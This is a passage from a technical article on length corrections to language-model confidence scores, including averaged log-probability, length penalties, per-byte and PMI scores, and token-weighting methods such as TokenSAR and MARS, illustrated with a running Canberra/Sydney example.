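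The problems with search also occur when a developer uses a score to pick the best of many responses. An imperfect score is too high for some wrong responses and too low for others, so picking the highest-scoring response favours those whose scores are too high. If 15 wrong responses are equally bad and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be too high by about 1.7 standard deviations on average. This selection effect doesn't occur when the developer scores only one response.

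Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this on 5,975 reasoning questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each reasoning step, they kept the candidates with the lowest perplexity. Compared with taking a single sample, choosing from 16 candidates at each step left the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B by 5.4 points and Mistral-7B by 3.9. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so the direct bias of summed log-probabilities towards short texts can't explain these results. When they replaced perplexity with a model trained to judge reasoning steps, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

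## Scores that correct for length

Translation researchers devised several corrections to stop beam search from choosing translations that were too short. Others come from multiple-choice tests, where the options often differ in length. Developers now use some of these formulas as confidence scores.

### Averages over tokens

The most common correction divides the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens, n. This gives the average log-probability. Its exponential is the geometric-mean token probability, and one divided by that is the perplexity:

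average log-probability = (1/n) × log p(y | x)

geometric-mean token probability = p(y | x)^(1/n)

perplexity = p(y | x)^(−1/n)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the probability each token would have if all were equally probable and the sequence probability stayed the same. For the eight-token sentence about Canberra, it is 0.832, and multiplying eight probabilities of 0.832 gives the sequence probability, 0.230.

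| Response | Sequence probability | Average log-probability | Geometric mean | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.230 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 0.082 | −0.31 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| "Sydney" | 0.270 | −0.65 | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| "Canberra" | 0.135 | −1.00 | 0.37 | 2.72 |

Average log-probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and perplexity always rank single responses identically by confidence. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, so it keeps the same order. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean, which reverses the order, but a lower perplexity means more confidence. All three scores therefore have the same AUROC and PRR.

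The geometric mean of the token probabilities and the average token log-probability rank single responses in the same order, but they can rank questions differently when each score is averaged over several responses. Suppose two samples for one question have geometric means of 0.9 and 0.1, and two samples for another both have 0.4. The first question scores higher on the geometric mean, averaging 0.5 against 0.4, but lower on log-probability, averaging −1.20 against −0.92.

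In the running example, averaging ranks the correct sentence above "Sydney", which had the highest raw probability. But it also ranks the wrong sentence, at 0.73, far above the correct one-word answer, at 0.37. Once the model has started a sentence, most of its words are nearly certain, and they raise the average whichever city the sentence names. The city name is only one of the sentence's eight tokens, compared with one of two in the short answers, so it has less effect on the sentence's average.

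The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) traces dividing by length to papers from 2013 and 2015. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) calls this method widely used, but more heuristic than using an explicit probability for each length. Kuhn and colleagues explain that using it to measure uncertainty assumes that a response's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. That assumption fails where longer answers are more often wrong.

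People usually present the geometric mean as the confidence score because it lies between 0 and 1. CVS Health's *Length-Normalized Sequence Probability* documents it as a scorer in the UQLM software library and says it allows fair comparison across lengths. A future version of the library will make it an option of the ordinary sequence probability scorer instead of a separate scorer.

Even without differences in length, its level can be hard to interpret. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, use it as one sign of confidence in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. On multiple-choice questions about academic texts from those data, accuracy rose with model size, but the normalised probability did not:

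| Model size | Accuracy | Normalised probability | The same on later events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 76% | 63% | 28% |
| 13 billion | 80% | 30% | 16% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 57% | 30% |

The last column covers questions that the models had failed to answer when given no options and that concern news from after the training data ended. Each model's score roughly halved on these questions, so it carries information about whether a question is familiar. But a score of 30% corresponded to familiar questions in one model and unfamiliar ones in another.

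### Partial penalties and rewards

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) introduced a weaker correction, with a setting α for its strength:

score = log p(y | x) / ((5 + n) / 6)^α

When α is 0, the divisor is 1 and the score is the raw log-probability. Raising α favours longer outputs, but the 5 in the formula weakens this effect for short ones. When α is 0.6, doubling the length from 2 to 4 tokens raises the divisor by 16%, while doubling from 200 to 400 raises it by about half. *Neural Machine Translation* prints the formula with 1 + n in place of 5 + n, which makes the correction much stronger for short outputs.

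| Response | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | −1.47 | −1.17 | −0.92 | −0.68 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | −2.50 | −1.98 | −1.57 | −1.15 |
| "Sydney" | −1.31 | −1.25 | −1.19 | −1.12 |
| "Canberra" | −2.00 | −1.91 | −1.83 | −1.72 |

When α is 0.3, the right sentence ranks first and the wrong sentence ranks last, which is a better order than either the raw score or the full average gives. Any α between about 0.19 and 0.36 gives this order, but finding that range requires examples with known answers, because the four responses alone don't show where it lies. No value of α can rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", because the correction depends only on the number of tokens, which is the same for both.

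Later tokens tend to be easier to predict than early ones, so log-probability tends to fall more slowly than in proportion to length, and the formula allows for this. Google's researchers chose it because it improved translations. Together with a second term, which penalises translations that leave out parts of the source, it raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. Both terms helped less after the researchers trained the model further with reinforcement learning. That training rewards the quality of whole translations, so it may already have removed some of the preference for short ones.

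Another correction adds a constant reward γ for every token:

score = log p(y | x) + γ × n

The glossing system from 1995 used this formula with a reward of 0.5 per word. Researchers have since tuned the reward to give the best translations, and Murray and Chiang learned it by gradient descent, which is also used to train the model. Other versions base the reward on an estimate of how long the output should be.

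With a reward of 0.5, the sentence about Canberra scores 2.53, the one about Sydney 1.50, "Sydney" −0.31 and "Canberra" −1.00. Averaging gives the same order. A token raises the score whenever its log-probability is above −γ. Here that means a probability above 0.61, which seven of the eight tokens in the Canberra sentence have. A long enough text of predictable words would score higher than any short answer, because each word with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.39. A much smaller reward, between 0.03 and 0.08, would again put the right sentence first and the wrong sentence last.

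The reward is based on the assumption that a typical response's log-likelihood falls by γ nats per token. If that holds, typical responses score about 0 whatever their length, and a positive score means that a response is more probable than usual for its length. But the typical rate depends on the model and the task. Yang and colleagues measured a rate nearly seven times as high for a base model writing stories as for a reasoning model answering science and maths questions. A reward tuned on one of these tasks would be badly wrong on the other.

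*Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* describes multiplying the sentence probability by a prior probability for its length, given the length of the source sentence. A constant reward of γ per token does the same with a prior that grows by a factor of e^γ per token. With a reward of 0.5, each length is 1.65 times as likely under this prior as the one before, without limit. No real distribution over lengths grows this way, although it may be a fair approximation over a narrow range.

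### Characters and bytes

In a multiple-choice test, evaluation software can score each option as a continuation of the question and count the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The options can differ greatly in length. In the English version of one medical question from *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, one option has 20 characters ("Intubate the patient") and another has 78.

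EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* sets out the scores in use. EleutherAI is a research group that maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models. The program reports accuracy twice for every multiple-choice task. The figure called acc uses the raw sum of token log-probabilities, and acc_norm divides that sum by the length in bytes:

score = log p(option | question) / number of bytes in the option

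A byte is a unit of computer storage. In the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an accented letter takes two, and most Chinese characters take three, so English text has nearly as many characters as bytes. The raw score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the option's own tokens, without an end token, so it is the log-probability that a response begins with the option.

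Bytes are counted because the number of tokens depends on the model. In the earlier example, one model writes "Canberra" as one token and another as two, with the same total probability of about 0.15. If both give the end token 0.90, the answer has a probability of about 0.135 under either model. But the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.37 over two tokens and 0.51 over three, so the second model looks more confident only because it splits the word. Dividing the log-probability by the word's eight letters, which are one byte each, gives −0.25 for both. A text has the same number of bytes under every model, so two models that give it the same probability also get the same score per byte.

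EleutherAI requires every task in its program to be independent of the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. The program therefore doesn't report the average log-probability per token, which the developers of GPT-3 used for most of their tasks. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* converts existing perplexities to a common number of tokens. If model A splits a text into n_A tokens and model B splits it into n_B, the total negative log-probability under B is n_B × log(perplexity of B). Dividing this by n_A instead of n_B puts B on A's scale. In the example, the second model's perplexity of 1.95 becomes 1.95^(3/2) = 2.72, the same as the first model's.

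Dividing by bytes assumes that uncertainty is spread evenly over the spelling. This can affect responses that have the same number of tokens. With the end token kept in the sum, the running example gives:

| Response | Bytes | Log-probability per byte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 37 | −0.040 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 35 | −0.071 |
| "Sydney" | 6 | −0.218 |
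| "Canberra" | 8 | −0.250 |

The order is the same as with the average per token, but the gap between the two single words is much smaller because "Canberra" has more letters than "Sydney". If the capital's name had ten letters and the same probability, it would score −0.200 and rank above "Sydney", even though the model's confidence in it would be unchanged.

Whether dividing by length matters depends on how much the options differ in length. *Evalita-LLM* found no significant difference between acc and acc_norm where the options were of similar length, as they are when the model only has to give a letter. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that the division often overcorrected, replacing the bias towards short options with one towards long options. Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, sets an explicit prior over answer lengths and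 computes each option's posterior probability, which takes that prior into account. This removes effects of length that are linear in the log-probability. Across several benchmarks, it had less length bias than either of the usual scores, and it requires no extra model runs.

### Subtracting the probability without the question

Some answers are probable whatever the question is, because they are common words or phrases. The last standard correction compares an answer's probability with the question to its probability without it:

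score = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

This difference is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). According to EleutherAI, the developers of GPT-3 used it for three sets of questions, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, and their only stated reason for choosing these was that it improved the results. Holtzman and colleagues replace the question with a neutral lead-in, so the second term reflects how common an answer is in that kind of task. Both versions require an extra run of the model for each option.

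To score the running example, suppose the model gives the four responses these probabilities when it hasn't seen the question:

| Response | With the question | Without it | PMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.230 | 0.00000028 | 13.62 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 0.082 | 0.00000010 | 13.62 |
| "Canberra" | 0.135 | 0.0004 | 5.82 |
| "Sydney" | 0.270 | 0.002 | 4.91 |

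"Sydney" is five times as probable as "Canberra" without the question and twice as probable with it. The question raises the probability of "Canberra" by a factor of 338 and that of "Sydney" by a factor of 135. A score based on this increase therefore ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney", which no correction based on the number of tokens could do.

However, the two sentences get the same score, so the score can't distinguish the right sentence from the wrong one. Each sentence restates the question before it names the city, so at that point the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to Canberra and 0.25 to the wrong city, with or without the question, and the subtraction cancels this difference.

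The sentences also score far above the single words, so PMI doesn't generally make responses of different lengths comparable. Each token contributes the difference between its log-probability with the question and without it. For a response sampled from the model, this difference is zero or positive on average, so the total tends to grow with length. PMI can cancel the low probability of a long option's wording only if that wording is about as improbable without the question as with it.

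Bayes' rule shows what PMI assumes. If the probabilities are consistent with one another, then

p(y | x) / p(y) = p(x | y) / p(x)

The probability of the question, p(x), is the same for all options, so ranking options by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable each would make the question. This order is right if all the options are equally likely to be correct beforehand. That assumption is reasonable for a test whose designer chose plausible wrong options. It is much less reasonable for free answers, because a common answer may be common because it is often right.

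*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested PMI and division by a power of the length on models that answer questions about images. Both raised accuracy when the right option was shorter and lowered it when the right option was longer. This mostly moved errors from one group of questions to another, and average accuracy rose only slightly or fell. The pattern is surprising for division, which normally favours long options.

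Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared raw, per-character and PMI scores for a different purpose, tracking a model's progress during training. They scored saved versions of 26 existing models with 2 billion parameters each. A useful score should rise steadily during training, be clearly above chance and rank the models consistently. Per-character scores did best overall, but won only 55% of their paired comparisons. PMI won 66% of comparisons on being clearly above chance, but only 18% on rising steadily. With three larger models, PMI's win rate on being above chance fell to 17%, so its advantage on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

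Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that raw and length-normalised scores are both sensitive to superficial features of the options. Their own score measures how much the question changes an option's probability, much as PMI is meant to, and it stayed stable when they altered the options.

### Why the corrected scores are not probabilities

A sequence probability is the probability that the model writes exactly that response. None of the corrected scores is the probability of any event. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to at most 1, but the geometric means of the four responses alone add up to 2.45. If every token probability is at least some positive minimum, the sum of the geometric means over all responses is infinite, because there are infinitely many responses and each has a geometric mean of at least that minimum.

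Unlike a text's probability, the geometric mean can also rise as the text gets longer. It is 0.50 for "The", 0.67 for "The capital" and 0.75 for "The capital of".

The other corrections can produce values above 1. With a reward of 0.5 per token, the exponential of the Canberra sentence's score is 12.5, and the PMI of "Sydney" corresponds to a ratio of 135. Qian and colleagues note in a footnote that the answer probabilities they report are the model's true probabilities only for the raw scores.

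This matters little for ranking responses, but it does matter for calculations that add probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, adds the probabilities of all the responses with the same meaning. With geometric means, the two responses that name Canberra would total 1.20. *MARS* (2024) notes that the length-normalised score doesn't correspond to a real distribution, but that researchers have used it as a set of "auxiliary probabilities" in place of the real ones.

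Dividing each score by the total makes the scores add up to 1. The Canberra sentence then gets 0.83 / 2.45 = 0.34. This number depends on which responses are on the list, and adding a fifth would lower it. It also differs from how often the model would produce that sentence, which is 0.230 of all responses and 0.230 / 0.717 = 0.32 of the four listed. The gap is much larger for "Sydney", which gets 0.21 from dividing the scores but would make up 0.38 of the four listed responses.

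### Entropy per token

Malinin and Gales carried the division by length over from choosing outputs to estimating uncertainty. Earlier researchers had sometimes done this too, but inconsistently, and Ielanskyi and colleagues credit Malinin and Gales with making it popular. Before averaging the negative log-probabilities of S sampled responses, Malinin and Gales divide each one by the length of its own response, nₛ:

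length-normalised predictive entropy ≈ −(1/S) × Σ (1/nₛ) × log p(yₛ | x), over the S sampled responses

If the four samples were the four responses in the running example, the estimate would be (0.65 + 1.00 + 0.18 + 0.31) / 4 = 0.54 nats per token. Without dividing by length, it would be 1.82 nats per response. Dividing by length also raises the two single-word responses' share of the total from 45% to 77%.

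They use the entropy rate because a distribution over long sequences can have a higher entropy than one over short sequences, which makes the two hard to compare. The entropy rate, a standard quantity in information theory, is the limit of the entropy of the first n tokens divided by n as n grows. Their reasoning is sound for a long text that the model has sampled itself, since minus the average log-probability is close to the average entropy of the steps that produced the text.

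A two-token answer is far from that limit, though, and when responses to one prompt differ in length, the formula doesn't even give the entropy divided by the mean length. In the earlier distribution, one response has a probability of 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, which gives an entropy of 4.15 nats. If the common response has 2 tokens and the others have 100, the entropy divided by the mean length is 0.08 nats per token. The formula converges to 0.21, because the short response makes up half of the samples and each sample counts equally regardless of length.

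Critics object that the length correction has no basis in probability theory. Aichberger and colleagues call the geometric mean a heuristic variant of the sequence probability. Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the first group, call dividing by length an ad hoc solution. Kuhn and colleagues used the correction in some of their own experiments but wrote that it had "little theoretical justification" despite its success in practice.

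Aichberger and colleagues base their objection to length normalisation on their derivation, in which the zero-one scoring rule leads to the probability of the mode, with no term for the number of tokens. Dividing by length can also change which response ranks first. In the running example, the mode is "Sydney", but the Canberra sentence has the highest geometric mean of the four responses. Someone estimating the mode's probability should therefore not normalise.

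But this doesn't settle which score to use for confidence. The entropy rate measures how uncertain a model is per token as it writes, and the mode's probability measures how likely the model is to produce its most probable response. The objection is correct that the entropy rate doesn't justify treating a geometric mean as a probability. The raw probability has a firmer derivation, but that doesn't make the scores of a one-word answer and a paragraph comparable, which is the problem Malinin and Gales wanted to solve.

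They tested their measures on translation from English into German and French, and on speech recognition. They trained ten models for each translation direction and six for speech recognition. The models within each group differed only in their random starting values, and their probabilities were combined. They used the measures to find sentences that the system had translated or transcribed badly, and to recognise inputs unlike the training data, such as sentences with scrambled words, recordings of meetings, or French text given to a system that translates from English.

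The responses came from beam search instead of sampling. Only the best one was used to find bad sentences, so the formula reduces to minus the average log-probability of that response's tokens. In a separate comparison, dividing by length raised the PRR on all five test sets, including from 0.56 to 0.69 on clear speech, from 0.27 to 0.67 on meetings and from 0.31 to 0.47 on German translations of news.

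Normalising also helped to recognise unusual inputs, except when the English-to-German system received French sentences. It often copied these to the output with high confidence, and the raw scores were much better at detecting them. Malinin and Gales suggest that a long sentence gives the system more chances to fail at copying a token. A few such failures noticeably change a sum but have little effect on an average over many confidently copied tokens.

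The grading metrics may have favoured normalised scores in the first task. Word error rate, used for the transcripts, is the number of errors divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. BLEU is also based on a proportion, the share of words and phrases that match the reference. Uncertainty per token is a natural predictor of an error rate per word. If a single mistake made the whole transcript wrong, longer transcripts would have more chances to fail, and dividing by length would leave that extra risk out of the score.

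## Length effects that remain after averaging

Dividing the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens often reverses the effect of length instead of removing it, so that longer responses look more confident. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin and colleagues fitted a straight line to uncertainty as a function of response length. For 2,000 German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.445 for the raw score, which is the negative sequence log-probability. It was −0.076 for the negative average log-probability, which they call perplexity, and −0.113 for mean token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the response's tokens. They rescaled lengths and scores, so the slopes show relative sizes and are not in nats per token.

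The reversal was consistent across three models and eight sets of translations. The slope for the average was negative in all 24 cases and statistically significant in 22. The next table gives the Llama slopes for translation, one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The last column gives the slope for response quality.

| Task | Raw score | Average | Mean token entropy | Quality |
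| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German-English translation | 0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| Summaries | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | 0.062 |
| Maths | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

The first three scores measure uncertainty, so their slopes should have the opposite sign to the slope for quality. For maths, the average's slope has the wrong sign, because the average indicates more confidence in longer solutions even though they are less often right. For summaries, the sign is right, since longer summaries are slightly better, but the slope is much steeper than the one for quality. Averaging also reverses the length effect for summaries, and the reversed effect is larger than the one averaging was supposed to remove.

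In the tables of Vashurin and colleagues, 45 of the 72 trends in translation quality with length are significant at the 5% level, although they treat quality as independent of length and write that most of the trends were not significant. Most are small, but for one of the two German-English sets the slope of quality was −0.176 with Llama, compared with −0.046 for the average. Some of the remaining link between length and quality is therefore real, even in translation.

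### Why longer responses get better averages

One possible cause is that later tokens are easier to predict. Yang and colleagues found that the entropy of the next token usually falls as a response goes on. Suppose the first ten tokens of every response have an average negative log-probability of 1 nat and all later ones 0.5. The average is then 1.0 for a 10-token response, 0.75 for 20 tokens and 0.55 for 100, even if the model is equally sure of all three answers. The slopes for mean token entropy fit this explanation, because that measure doesn't depend on which token the model picked. But the slopes compare responses to different prompts, so they could also arise because prompts that need long responses call for more predictable text.

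The second possible cause is dilution, in which the tokens that give the answer count for less in the average as the response gets longer. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", only one of the eight tokens answers the question. Halving the probability of "Canberra" from 0.70 to 0.35 lowers the sentence's geometric-mean token probability from 0.83 to 0.76. If the response continued for another 32 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the same change would lower the mean only from 0.93 to 0.91. The long response with "Canberra" at 0.35 would therefore score higher than the short one with "Canberra" at 0.70 (0.91 against 0.83). The average also gives "Canberra" no more weight than tokens unrelated to the answer, so halving the probability of "The" would have the same effect.

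There is some direct evidence that routine tokens make up much of the score. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, deleted each token of a response in turn and measured how much the meaning changed. In OPT-13B's answers to questions about short passages, most tokens had little effect on the meaning, but together they contributed far more to the summed negative log-probability than the meaningful tokens did, partly because there were so many of them.

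*MARS* shows that a confidence score's performance depends on which tokens are given the most weight. A name such as "Shakespeare" may be two tokens, and once a model has written "Shake", the second is almost certain. The paper's experiment weighted each phrase in an answer by importance. With Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, placing a phrase's weight on its least certain token gave an AUROC of 0.751. Placing it on the most certain token gave 0.699, slightly below the plain average's 0.702.

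Averages over fewer tokens also vary more. Suppose token log-probabilities are independent, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 nat. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.5 over 4 tokens and 0.1 over 100. If we treat the averages as normally distributed, a threshold of −0.8 would reject 27% of the four-token responses but only 0.1% of the 100-token ones. The highest scores would also belong mostly to short responses. This effect doesn't change the expected average with length, so it can't explain the slopes, but it remains after a correction has removed them.

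### Subtracting the trend

UNCERTAINTY-LINE removes the slope directly:

1. Collect responses from the model on the task in question, and record the uncertainty u and length n of each. This step needs no labels.
2. Fit a straight line to them, û(n) = αn + β.
3. For each new response, subtract the value of the line at its length, which leaves the residual u − û(n).

The residual shows whether a response is more or less uncertain than usual for its length. Suppose the fitted line for the average negative log-probability is 0.50 − 0.002n, where n is the number of tokens. The line predicts 0.46 for a 20-token translation, so one with an average of 0.45 has a residual of −0.01. It predicts 0.30 for a 100-token translation, so one with an average of 0.35 has a residual of +0.05. The longer translation therefore ranks as less certain by residual, even though its average is lower.

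For the raw score, this is equivalent to adding the constant reward per token. Subtracting αn from −log p(y | x) ranks responses in the same order as adding αn to log p(y | x), so α replaces the reward γ. The regression estimates α from unlabelled responses, whereas translation researchers tuned γ to give the best translations.

When quality really does change with length, removing the whole trend would discard useful information. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit a second line to labelled examples, q̂(n) = δn + c, which predicts quality from length. The corrected score is then

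u − û(n) − q̂(n)

Subtracting the expected quality raises the uncertainty at lengths where responses tend to be worse. If accuracy is typically 0.9 at 50 tokens and 0.6 at 200, and two responses of these lengths have the same residual, the longer one gets an uncertainty 0.3 higher. The residual and the expected quality need comparable scales, since the formula otherwise subtracts an accuracy from a number of nats.

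Vashurin and colleagues used only the first line for translation and both lines for summaries and maths. They tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on translation, and two of them on the other tasks. The table gives the average gain in PRR. COMET, XCOMET and MetricX are automatic measures of translation quality.

| Score | Translation, COMET | Translation, XCOMET | Translation, MetricX | Summaries | Maths |
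| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average log-probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

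In translation, the correction helps the raw score most because that score has the steepest slope, but it doesn't make the raw score the best. With Llama and COMET, the correction raises the mean PRR over the eight translation sets from 0.37 to 0.46 for the raw score, from 0.41 to 0.49 for the per-token average, and from 0.44 to 0.55 for mean token entropy.

Correcting a steep length slope does not always improve a score much. Average log-likelihood and mean token entropy had their steepest slopes on summaries, but correcting them raised PRR by only 0.01. In maths, the correction raised the PRR of average log-likelihood by 0.09. Part of that gain arises because longer solutions are more often labelled wrong, so the corrected score uses length itself as a sign of error.

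The correction can also make the scores less useful for ranking translations by quality. For Finnish to English, it lowered the PRR of mean token entropy under XCOMET by 0.02 or 0.03 for all three models. XCOMET scored longer translations in this set higher, so the fall in uncertainty with length was at least partly justified. The version of the correction for translation removes that fall without checking whether it is justified.

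A straight line can fit only a limited range of lengths. The line in the example, 0.50 − 0.002n, reaches zero at 250 tokens, and an average negative log-probability can't be negative. Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves. On the same eight translation sets with Llama and COMET, a quadratic fit raised the PRR of the corrected raw score from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered that of the corrected average from 0.49 to 0.43. A cubic fit gave 0.48 and 0.49 respectively.

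A line fitted to one task may also be wrong for another. With Gemma 2 9B, the slope of the average score against length ranged from −0.004 to −0.175 across the translation sets. Vashurin and colleagues expect a linear fit to be less suitable for dialogue and multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty may rise and fall in phases. The line corrects only the typical score at each length, so averages still vary more among short responses than among long ones.

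### Giving the answer more weight

Regression makes the same adjustment to all responses of the same length, so it can't repair dilution. The alternative is to give the tokens unequal weights:

score = w₁ × log p(y₁ | x) + … + wₙ × log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The weights add up to 1, and setting each to 1/n gives the plain average. The table shows the exponential of the score for the running example with equal weights, with half the weight spread evenly and half on the city's name, and with all the weight on the city's name.

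| Response | Equal weights | Half on the city | All on the city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| "Sydney" | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| "Canberra" | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Moving half the weight to the city name more than triples the gap between the right and the wrong sentence. Weighting can't put the one-word answer "Canberra" above "Sydney", because the model gives the wrong city a higher probability.

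Token weights are easy to choose when the answer always appears in a known place. In *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*, Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had two Llama models predict properties of crystals and write each prediction as a number in a fixed format. They argue that an average over the whole response still varies with length because longer responses contain more tokens with low uncertainty, though they don't measure this. Their score averages only over the tokens of the number's integer part, including the sign and decimal point. They leave out the later digits because many candidates are plausible there, which lowers the probabilities even when the prediction is good. Higher confidence went with smaller errors after the models were fine-tuned on the task, but had no clear relationship with error before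 fine-tuning.

Free text needs some other way to find the tokens that matter. The method of Duan and colleagues, TokenSAR, uses their deletion test. For each token, it computes

relevance = 1 − similarity between the response and the response without that token

and divides by the sum of the relevances, so that the weights add up to 1. A separate model, RoBERTa-large, judges the similarity of the two texts with the question attached. The method needs no labels, but this model, which has about 355 million parameters, must run once for every token in the response.

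TokenSAR improves only slightly on simpler scores. Duan and colleagues tested four models trained to follow instructions on two question sets, with five sampled answers per question. TokenSAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for averaging over tokens and 0.675 for the raw sum. In a second comparison, mostly with models trained only to predict text, TokenSAR reached 0.715, averaging 0.712 and the raw sum 0.643. TokenSAR was only 0.003 better than the best unweighted score in both tests, but that score was the raw sum in the first and the average in the second. The larger gains in the paper come from a second step that compares the sampled answers with one another.

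TokenSAR's weights may be least useful on long answers. *MARS* gives the example of a 27-word sentence that names the Burj Khalifa as the tallest building in the world and adds some description. TokenSAR gave nearly every token about the same weight, and the highest weight went to "engineering". Deleting one piece of a name, such as "hal" from "Khalifa", hardly changes the meaning of a long sentence. This single example was chosen to favour a competing method, but it shows a difficulty with deleting one token at a time.

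MARS, the method of that paper, therefore removes whole phrases. A model trained to judge whether an answer matches a reference compares the shortened answer with the full one, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. The more a phrase matters to the match, the more importance it gets, and its tokens share this equally. Each token's weight is

w = 1/(2n) + importance/2

This is the "half on the city" scheme from the table. In the Burj Khalifa example, 84% of the importance went to that phrase.

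Running the judging model once per phrase would be slow, so *MARS* trains a smaller, 110-million-parameter model to find the phrases and their importance in one run. Preparing the training data took about 200 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), and the training itself took 7 hours. In use, the small model adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a 7-billion-parameter language model.

With one response per question, MARS had a higher AUROC than the plain average for all five models on all three question sets. The average gain was 0.049 on TriviaQA, 0.024 on Natural Questions and 0.013 on WebQA. The weighting model had learned from training questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so the WebQA gain may be the best guide to how it does on new material. On 415 medical questions, which often needed answers several sentences long, the AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. This is disappointing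 because dilution should be worst in long answers. The experiments also leave out the raw score, so they don't show how much of the gain a developer could get by not averaging at all. Ye and colleagues still used MARS in place of the length-normalised score in 2026.

### Weights from the model's own attention

In Contextualized Sequence Likelihood, Lin and colleagues take the weights from the language model itself. Its attention heads are components that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. The method has four steps:

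1. Insert the question and the response into a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct.
2. Run the model on this prompt once, ignore its verdict, and read how much attention each head pays to each token of the response at the last position of the prompt.
3. Use 1,000 questions with graded answers to find the ten heads whose attention gives the score with the highest AUROC.
4. Average the attention of those ten heads, rescale it to add up to 1, and use it to weight the log-probabilities of the original response.

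The selection matters because Llama 2 13B has 1,600 heads, and most heads serve other purposes, such as tracking grammar. The useful ones are fairly easy to identify. In a test with Mistral 7B, the ranking of heads on the 1,000 graded questions correlated at over 0.97 with their ranking on the remaining questions.

The next table gives AUROC averaged over three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In CoQA, the model answers questions about a passage, and in the other two datasets it answers from memory.

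| Question set | Raw score | Average | TokenSAR | Contextualized Sequence Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.901 |
| CoQA | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.761 |

The attention weights did better than the raw score, the average and TokenSAR for every model on every question set. In this independent test of TokenSAR, its lead over the average was at most 0.009. Asking the models directly whether their answers were right gave an average AUROC of only 0.61, so the attention under such a prompt seems more useful than their replies.

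More than half of the gain appears to depend on having graded answers to the same kind of question. When Lin and colleagues chose the heads on CoQA and applied them to TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the average gain over equal weights fell from 0.029 to 0.012. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the result varied widely with the random choice of graded questions. Averaging over all the heads, which needs no graded answers, still beat equal weights.

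The method needs only one extra run of the model, but it requires access to the model's attention, so it won't work with a commercial service that returns only text and log-probabilities. Its prompt is also specific to question answering.

All three papers evaluate their weights by AUROC, not by how the score changes with length. Weights that improve the ranking may therefore still leave some of the length effect.

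### The least confident stretch of a reasoning text

Dilution may be much worse in reasoning texts, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A single mistaken step may decide the answer but hardly affect the average. One extreme remedy, which appears as a baseline in *CoT-UQ* (2025), is to use only the lowest token probability. In the sentence about Canberra, that is the 0.50 for "The", which doesn't measure confidence in the city. This method also brings back the original bias towards short outputs, because adding tokens can lower the minimum but never raise it.

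Scores based on windows are a compromise. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, average over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and then summarise the windows in one of three ways:

- the lowest window
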